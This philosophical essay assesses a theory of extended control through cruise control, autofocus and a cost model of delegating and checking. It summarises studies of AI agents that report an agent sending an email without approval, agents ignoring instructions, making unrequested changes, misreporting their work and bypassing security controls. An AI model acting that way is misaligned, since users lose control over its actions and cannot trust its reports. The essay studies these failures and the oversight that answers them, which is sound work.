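Checking had the best success rate in the photographer's table, but the table didn't include the effort it took. If Caroline watches her speedometer for the whole hour to make sure the cruise control is working, turning it on saves her very little effort. Watching for trucks takes little extra effort, because she has to look at the road anyway to steer.

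The cost is easiest to see in a task that a person could do herself in *h* minutes. If she delegates it, she spends *s* minutes giving instructions and *c* minutes checking the result. With probability *p* the result is no good, and she then has to do the whole task by hand. Delegation saves her time only if

s + c + ph < h

Suppose she wants a report that would take her an hour to write, and instructions take five minutes.

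| Chance of failure | Minutes spent checking | Average total | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 15 | 32 | 28 |
| 1 in 5 | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| 1 in 3 | 40 | 65 | −5 |

The device is equally good in the first two rows, and only the difficulty of checking its work differs. The calculation understates the benefit of using the device if she can repair a bad report instead of starting again, and overstates it if her check misses some errors.

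If she skipped the check, the device would save her 55 minutes, but one report in five would go out with an error. That might be acceptable for notes that only she will read.

If she checks every tenth report, she spends a tenth of the time that checking them all would take, but lets through about nine in ten of the bad ones. She also gains evidence about the device, though slowly. After 300 reports she would have checked 30, and by the 3/n rule, finding nothing wrong in those 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

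Parasuraman and Riley also list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. This is a problem because people often delegate to a device when they have too much else to do, which is when they are least able to check it.

### Students and an agent that sent the email

Checking only the steps that cannot be undone would keep the effort down, and students in a recent experiment wanted roughly this. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send messages. None of the students had used it before. The agent found a payment deadline, drafted and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students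 rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

Students trusted the agent least when it handled the email, with an average rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish to approve the agent's actions was also strongest for the email, averaging 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the others. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that an agent acted beyond what the person would have authorised, even if it did the work well.

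The assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such reaction. The agent only identified a file, and the students could look at it before submitting anything.

The quality of the email may have contributed to their reaction. They rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority, since the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but thought it should still have waited for a person to review the text. In Gentry's sense, the student had delegated the sending but wanted to keep the final say, which Miller and Parasuraman's definition of delegation leaves with the person who delegates.

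Afterwards, none of the 20 students ruled out using the agent. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones. Fifteen wanted better previews of what it was about to do. Wanting to limit or check what they delegated seems sensible, since the agent was good at finding files but gave them no chance to stop an email.

The students stated these intentions after a session of about 45 minutes, and none of them used the agent for a month. They all did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. Their version of OpenClaw didn't ask for approval before sending, and an agent that asked might have caused no regret.

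### Watching over AI agents

People with more experience of agents respond somewhat differently. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for descriptions of failures of delegation. The model found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the instances into 23 categories. In the most common category, at 15 per cent of instances, the agent kept running without getting anywhere. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13 per cent and departed from the expected or agreed course of action in 12 per cent.

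These shares show what people post about, not how often agents fail, and most of the larger communities were about coding. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

One user complained that an agent strayed from its instructions so often that "babysitting" it took several times longer than doing the work would have. This case matches the bottom row of the table above, but with a much larger loss.

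In July and August 2026 the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each user read about five kinds of failure and, for each, said whether they had experienced it and what they would do about it. About half of the 365 responses concerned failures the user had experienced.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only thought it plausible. They were also more willing to go on delegating, by almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Algorithm aversion would suggest the opposite, but the survey is poor evidence against it. The researchers recruited people who use agents regularly, so the sample would have excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Those who remained may also have learned how to deal with these failures.

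One respondent's agent changed more than it should have. The respondent discarded all its changes and made the repair by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate again. Afterwards, the respondent gave the agent stricter limits and reviewed every change instead of trusting its summary.

The most common longer-term remedy for failures people had experienced was changing the instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the remedies they described. Others checked the agent's work themselves, especially when it had misreported what it had done, or restricted its permissions when it had exceeded its authority. The survey had no separate category for giving up the agent, so it can't show how many users would take a task away from the agent altogether.

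Checking may not catch the most serious failures. Across the 23 categories, respondents tended to rate more serious kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control, as harder to notice. Some of them were rating failures they had only imagined, and they may have assumed that anything so serious would be hidden.

After an agent fails, its user can rewrite the instructions, an option the photographer doesn't have with his autofocus. This takes little effort and may work if the original request was vague. But if the agent ignored a clear instruction, a user who writes a stricter one is still relying on it to follow instructions. Removing its permission to send emails prevents it from sending them even if it ignores instructions, provided it can't get around the restriction. Yet respondents who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions than those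 who had experienced one.

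## Whether the person and the device form one control system

A person who takes away an AI agent's permission to send emails is treating the agent as separate from herself and in need of restraint. Gentry thinks a person and a device can be more closely connected than this, and he regards a photographer and a camera as a single control system when his three criteria hold. A critic can agree that the photographer controls the autofocus and that the autofocus controls the lens, but still consider the photographer and the autofocus two separate controllers.

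### Two controllers in one room

Suppose a room has a heater that comes on below 20 degrees and an air conditioner that comes on above 18. Each responds to a temperature that the other is changing, but they are two controllers working against each other. If the owner reset the air conditioner to come on above 24, they would keep the room comfortable between them, but it isn't obvious that this would make them one controller.

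To infer that the person and the device form one control system just because they are connected would be what Adams and Aizawa call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Gentry distinguishes being connected to something from being part of it in terms of time, because causes and effects unfold over a period, whereas a part belongs to its whole at a single moment. He has some sympathy with philosophers who doubt that the inference is a fallacy, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it is.

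He considers two ways a critic might use it against him. She might say that being connected to a controller doesn't make the camera a controller, so he needs a theory of control. Or she might grant him the theory and point out that delegation, as he defines it, only makes the camera causally dependent on the photographer. He would then have shown that one controller switches on another, but not that they are one system.

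Adams and Aizawa think a common function and a common mechanism unify a system, which doesn't help Gentry much. The muscles that turn the eye have no natural connection with the muscles of the calf, but both belong to the muscular system because they meet these two conditions. A photographer's eye and hand don't share a mechanism with the camera's phase-detection sensor. Gentry could say that the photographer and the camera at least share the general properties of control, but two thermostats in different cities also share those properties without forming one system.

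### From marble to cameras

Gentry uses his theory of control to answer the critic who doubts that the camera is a controller. Anyone who accepts the theory can decide whether it is one by examining its mechanism, regardless of who is holding it. To show that the photographer and the camera are one system, he turns to work on constitution, the relation between a statue and the marble it is made of.

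The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a new thing, a statue, comes into existence when an artist carves a piece of marble, gives it a title and exhibits it. The statue occupies the same space as the marble but has properties that the marble lacked, such as the power to move people. The marble could have existed without the statue, but once the right circumstances hold, the statue must exist too.

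Robert Wilson changed this last condition so that the account would cover groups. A corporation has no physical boundary, so it can't occupy the same space as the people who run it. Wilson instead requires "agency coincidence", meaning that two agents "undertake precisely the same actions" at a given time. For example, when a corporation buys a competitor, one employee may negotiate and another may sign, but the employees as a group and the corporation both buy the competitor.

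Gentry applies this to the camera in four steps:

- The photographer and the camera can both exist without forming a system, and often do.
- In the right circumstances, which are his three criteria, a system comes into existence.
- The system takes focused pictures of a particular subject, and so do the photographer and the camera together, so they are agency coincident.
- The photographer and the camera therefore constitute one control system.

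He counts the camera as an agent only in the very general sense that it pursues a goal. He also expects some readers to object that agency coincidence is too loose a relation to count as constitution. He replies that there may be several kinds of constitution, since water is nothing more than an arrangement of its molecules but a statue takes more than marble. His conclusion depends on Wilson's account, though, and he is agnostic about whether that account is true.

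The third step has a more serious problem. It compares what the system does with what the pair does, and so assumes that the system exists. We have separate evidence that a corporation exists, because it can own a building and outlast everyone who works there. But when the photographer puts his camera down, no system remains that could own the photos. A critic who counts two controllers will agree that they take photos together, but will see no third thing that coincides with them.

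Gentry could look for a new property, like the statue's power to move people. The best candidate is the ability to take sharp photos of sprinters repeatedly. The camera certainly lacks this ability by itself, and the photographer may too. But the ability doesn't settle whether they form one control system, because two separate controllers can also do together what neither could do alone, as the heater and the air conditioner do once the owner has reset the dial.

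### Hammers, fridges and taxis

A carpenter and her hammer also perform one action, so the argument might wrongly imply that they form one control system. Wilson would even count the hammer as an agent, since his list of agents includes tables and rocks. The table compares four pairs by Gentry's criteria.

| Pair | What they do together | Does the second member measure and correct? | Does the first member engage it and rightly expect it to work? |
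|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer and camera | Take sharp photos | Yes | Yes |
| Carpenter and hammer | Drive in a nail | No | She rightly expects it to work, but it does nothing by itself |
| Owner and fridge | Keep milk cold | Yes | Yes |
| Passenger and taxi driver | Get the passenger to the station | Yes | Yes |

The criteria exclude the hammer, but only because they require a device to process information, and the hammer receives none about the nail. Agency coincidence does not help to exclude it.

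The fridge is harder to exclude. Suppose its owner sets it to four degrees and goes away for a fortnight. It measures and corrects its own temperature, she rightly expects it to, and it does so because she switched it on. Yet it is hard to believe that she and the fridge form one control system while she is away. Gentry might say that the system lapses when she leaves because information no longer passes between them, and he does call such an exchange crucial. That seems sensible, but the exchange isn't one of his three criteria, and it appears to matter more than expectation does to whether they form one system.

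The taxi driver isn't an artifact, so Gentry's criteria, as worded, don't apply to him. But Gentry borrowed his argument for unity from groups of people, so he can't easily object that the driver is a person. He may not want to, because he suggests that extended control could be a basis for a theory of group agency. In that case, calling the photographer and his camera one control system is a weaker claim than it sounded, because any taxi passenger and driver would also form one.

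Modelling the pair on a corporation raises another difficulty. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish an extended agent, which is a person with a device as part of her, from a collective agent, which is a person plus another agent. They put AI devices that do part of their users' thinking in the extended category because the devices are not autonomous. Gentry, however, requires a device to maintain control autonomously, and his model for unity is a collective. He can reply that an autofocus is autonomous only in doing its one job without help, not in choosing that job. Still, as a device works more independently, it becomes less like a part of the person and more like a colleague.

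### What expectation adds

A carpenter expects the head of her hammer to stay on. If it is loose and flies off, she was wrong about what the hammer could do. People need reasonable expectations to use any tool well, including tools that nobody would count as part of a control system. Such expectations therefore can't be enough to make a person and a device one control system, though they might still be necessary.

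Two photographers standing side by side with identical cameras could press the same buttons at the same moments and get equally sharp photos. Suppose one expects his autofocus to work, while the other has heard that his is broken and is only trying it out. By Gentry's criteria, only the first has formed a system with his camera, although both cameras are doing the same thing.

If something changed, the two men would behave differently, because the sceptic would keep a hand near the focus ring and take over as soon as the picture went soft, perhaps too soon. A person's expectation guides when he steps in, much as a measurement guides a controller, and this is a fair reason to count the expectation as part of the system, if there is one. But false expectations also guide people. Caroline's false belief that her car will slow down for trucks keeps her foot off the brake. A thermostat whose sensor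 reads three degrees too high is still one control system, and by the same reasoning, a person with a false expectation is still part of a system, though one that works badly. Gentry concludes instead that there is no system.

Clark and Chalmers also require Otto to trust his notebook, but trust is more plausibly essential there. Autofocus brings a lens into focus whether or not anyone trusts it, whereas Clark and Chalmers want to show that Otto *believes* the museum is on 53rd Street, and accepting something without checking it is a large part of believing it. If he asked a passer-by to confirm every entry, the notebook would hold evidence for his beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves.

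Trust can also work against control. The officers of the Royal Majesty accepted their GPS positions about as automatically as Otto accepts his notes, and lost track of their ship. *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* (Tomczyk, 2023) describes further conditions that other philosophers have proposed for the extended mind, and some of them suit control better. Robert Clowes requires that the person be able to scrutinise and revise, at least minimally, what the device contributes. Kim Sterelny requires that the person has adapted the device to their own use and changed their habits to incorporate it. A photographer who has chosen his own focus settings and learned when to switch to manual would meet both conditions, and meeting them would tend to make his photos sharper.

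### The comparison with the body

Gentry thinks that a false expectation breaks up the system, mainly because of his comparison with a brain that sends commands the body can't carry out.

The comparison has some merit. Scientists who study movement generally think the brain learns to predict the results of its commands and revises its predictions when the results differ. It does this for tools as well as limbs. In a common experiment, people steer a computer cursor that moves at an angle to the hand. They miss the target at first, but with practice they hit it without much thought. They have come to rely on a device by learning what it does, as the photographer has with his autofocus.

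However, a wrong prediction doesn't break the connection between planning and movement for the person in such an experiment. Her misses get smaller because the two are working together and she learns from each miss. If a wrong prediction broke up the system, nothing would be left to correct it. The same is true outside the laboratory. If someone's leg has gone numb and she falls because she expected it to hold her, it is still her leg.

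The brain's predictions also differ from beliefs. When the experimenter returns the cursor to normal, people tend to miss in the opposite direction for a while, even if they know about the change. But Caroline could correct her belief about trucks by reading one sentence in a manual. She also presses a button once and the cruise control then works for an hour, so her brain has few movements and results to learn from. The comparison fits the pilot of a remote-controlled plane much better, who moves a joystick and sees the plane respond.

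### Agents and instruments

Tomczyk denies that an extended mind implies an extended agent. She allows that a device may be part of the mental states behind an action, but argues that only the human being is an autonomous agent. In her view, autonomous agency depends on conscious experience, including the feeling of being the author of an action and putting effort into it. Without a feeling of control, a person wouldn't believe she was in control, and it would be hard to hold her responsible for what she did. A camera has no such experience, even when it is attached to a photographer.

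Gentry can accept most of this, because a thermostat controls a temperature without feeling anything. But this makes agency coincidence harder to defend. The photographer takes pictures deliberately, perhaps because a newspaper has promised to pay him. If he alone can act deliberately, the system isn't doing precisely what he does, and they share only action in the thin sense that applies to a thermostat.

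Tomczyk also discusses wheelchairs that people steer with brain signals. An error might make the device take over just as a user intends to move the chair, and the device might happen to move it as she intended. Intuitively, she didn't move it. Tomczyk explains this with Myles Brand's condition that an intention must be the proximate cause of an action, with nothing intervening. This seems too strict for cruise control. The device is the proximate cause of every small adjustment, so Caroline would not be holding her speed at all. A better explanation would be that the wheelchair's movement was caused in an abnormal way, like that of Frankie's ball, whereas the cruise control is working as usual.

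Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) replies to Sven Nyholm's 2018 proposal that people collaborate with self-driving cars and similar machines. Köhler accepts that such machines are agents in a minimal sense, since they represent their surroundings and act on goals. But on Michael Bratman's theory, two agents act together only if each intends that the two of them do the thing, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A self-driving car can do its job without meeting any of these conditions. Its goal is to drive to an address, and the passenger's is to use it to get home.

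Köhler concludes that people use these machines as instruments, as they use horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs. A dog can be its handler's instrument even though it has goals and perceptions. This description easily fits the photographer's camera, and it does not require a theory of statues or corporations. It also fits the cases that were difficult for Gentry's criteria, because a fridge remains its owner's instrument while she is on holiday.

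Gentry's description might still be worth keeping if it explained something that Köhler's leaves out. The Asiana crash may be an example. Investigators couldn't explain it by studying the pilot or the autothrottle alone, and had to study how the two interacted. This is a good reason to treat a person and a device as one unit when analysing what they do. It doesn't prove that they are one thing, because investigators of a train collision also have to study both trains together, even though the trains are separate things.

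### Extended control in place of extended cognition

Gentry suggests that philosophers should prefer extended control to extended cognition because scientists and engineers understand control better than thinking. A theory of control also supplies the premise he needs to avoid the coupling-constitution fallacy. And it is more natural to say that a thermostat controls the temperature than that a notebook thinks.

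He has a good case that devices like cruise control and autofocus control things. We can say what an autofocus controls and count how often it succeeds without deciding whether it thinks. Ordinary speech also supports this part of his theory, since people say that a thermostat controls the temperature. But they don't mean that the thermostat and its owner are one controller, as the other part of his theory claims. The theory of control doesn't support that claim either, which is why he needed Baker and Wilson.

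Extended control also can't replace extended cognition in the case of Otto's notebook, the example that made extended cognition famous. The notebook doesn't measure or correct anything, so by Gentry's criteria no control extends to it. It also saves Otto a great deal of mental work despite having no autonomy. This counts against Gentry's claim that we can describe the mental work a device saves a person by saying how autonomous the device is, without appealing to extended cognition.

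Gentry says that a more autonomous robot depends less on its user, and that anyone who talks about levels of autonomy is implicitly committed to extended control. But on his own account, delegation requires the device to depend on the person, so a robot that needed nobody would not extend anyone else's control, even if it had a lot of control itself.

### Who is responsible

Gentry takes no position on whether control matters morally. If it does, his expectation criterion has an awkward result. Suppose Caroline hits the truck because she wrongly expected her car to slow down. By his criterion, her control did not extend to slowing the car. If people were responsible only for what they control, her mistake would relieve her of responsibility.

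Gentry's test gives the same result whether a dealer misled the user or she never opened the manual, though we would blame her much more in the second case.

Köhler's account can distinguish the two cases because, under it, everyone who makes, sells or uses an instrument has duties. Someone who sells a dangerous dog, for example, must train it properly and tell the buyer about the risks, and the buyer must learn about them. A dealer who misled Caroline therefore failed in his duty, and Caroline failed in hers if she ignored the manual. Köhler adds that when everyone has taken due care and the risk was low enough, the harm is an accident for which nobody is responsible.

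Telakivi and colleagues ask whether a device can change a person's standing as a moral agent. They say a moral agent must be able to make free choices, work out what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and act on her conclusion. In one of their hypothetical cases, Riku can't read other people's emotions and often upsets them without noticing. With a helmet that recognises emotions, he becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he wasn't before. In another, Jari buys a device to improve his memory, but it sometimes shows him events that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on them. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate adequately.

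Jari's false expectation matters here as much as the faulty device. If he knew the device invented memories, he could check with a friend before accusing her of anything, and he might deliberate as well as he ever did. Telakivi and colleagues say that how we should judge such users depends on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. Riku's expectations matter too. If his helmet misread faces and he believed it, he might treat people worse than when he knew he couldn't tell what they felt.

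They also notice that people tend to count a helpful device as part of the agent and a harmful one as an obstacle to her. They think this may be justified, because we identify a moral agent by the capacities that make her one. Gentry's criteria produce a similar asymmetry, since the device belongs to the system only while the person is right about it. This would let a user take credit for her successes and blame the device for her failures.

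Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, suggests that if an AI system extends a person's agency, controlling it may be a form of self-control, which many people value for its own sake. He divides control into several aspects, including whether a thing follows our wishes and whether we can understand it, monitor it, intervene and stop it. On this account, Caroline's mistake reduces her understanding of the car and gives her less reason to monitor the road for trucks, but she can still brake. She has therefore lost only some of her control, which is more plausible than Gentry's all-or-nothing verdict.

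Nyholm compares losing control of such a system to drinking too much, getting into a car and then losing control of it. The comparison is fair to a driver who didn't bother to read the manual, but not to one misled by a dealer, because people generally know when they have been drinking.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that philosophers should worry less about finding someone to blame and more about "control gaps". An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to unacceptable risk. They treat a partly autonomous machine and its operator as one system, and say that the operator must understand how the machine works and how she can influence it. A false expectation can therefore create a control gap before anything goes wrong. If we extend their idea to ordinary cruise control,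 Caroline had a gap for the whole hour on the empty road, and would have had one even if the truck had never appeared.

They place a duty to close such gaps on designers, manufacturers and regulators, among others. A person is to blame only if she knew, or should have known, that she was doing wrong. A driver misled by the manufacturer may therefore have an excuse, and the blame may pass to the manufacturer. A driver who chose not to find out what her car could do is more like a drunk driver, whom we blame for the earlier decision to drive. Caroline could then be responsible for hitting the truck even though, by Gentry's criteria, her control never extended to slowing down for it.
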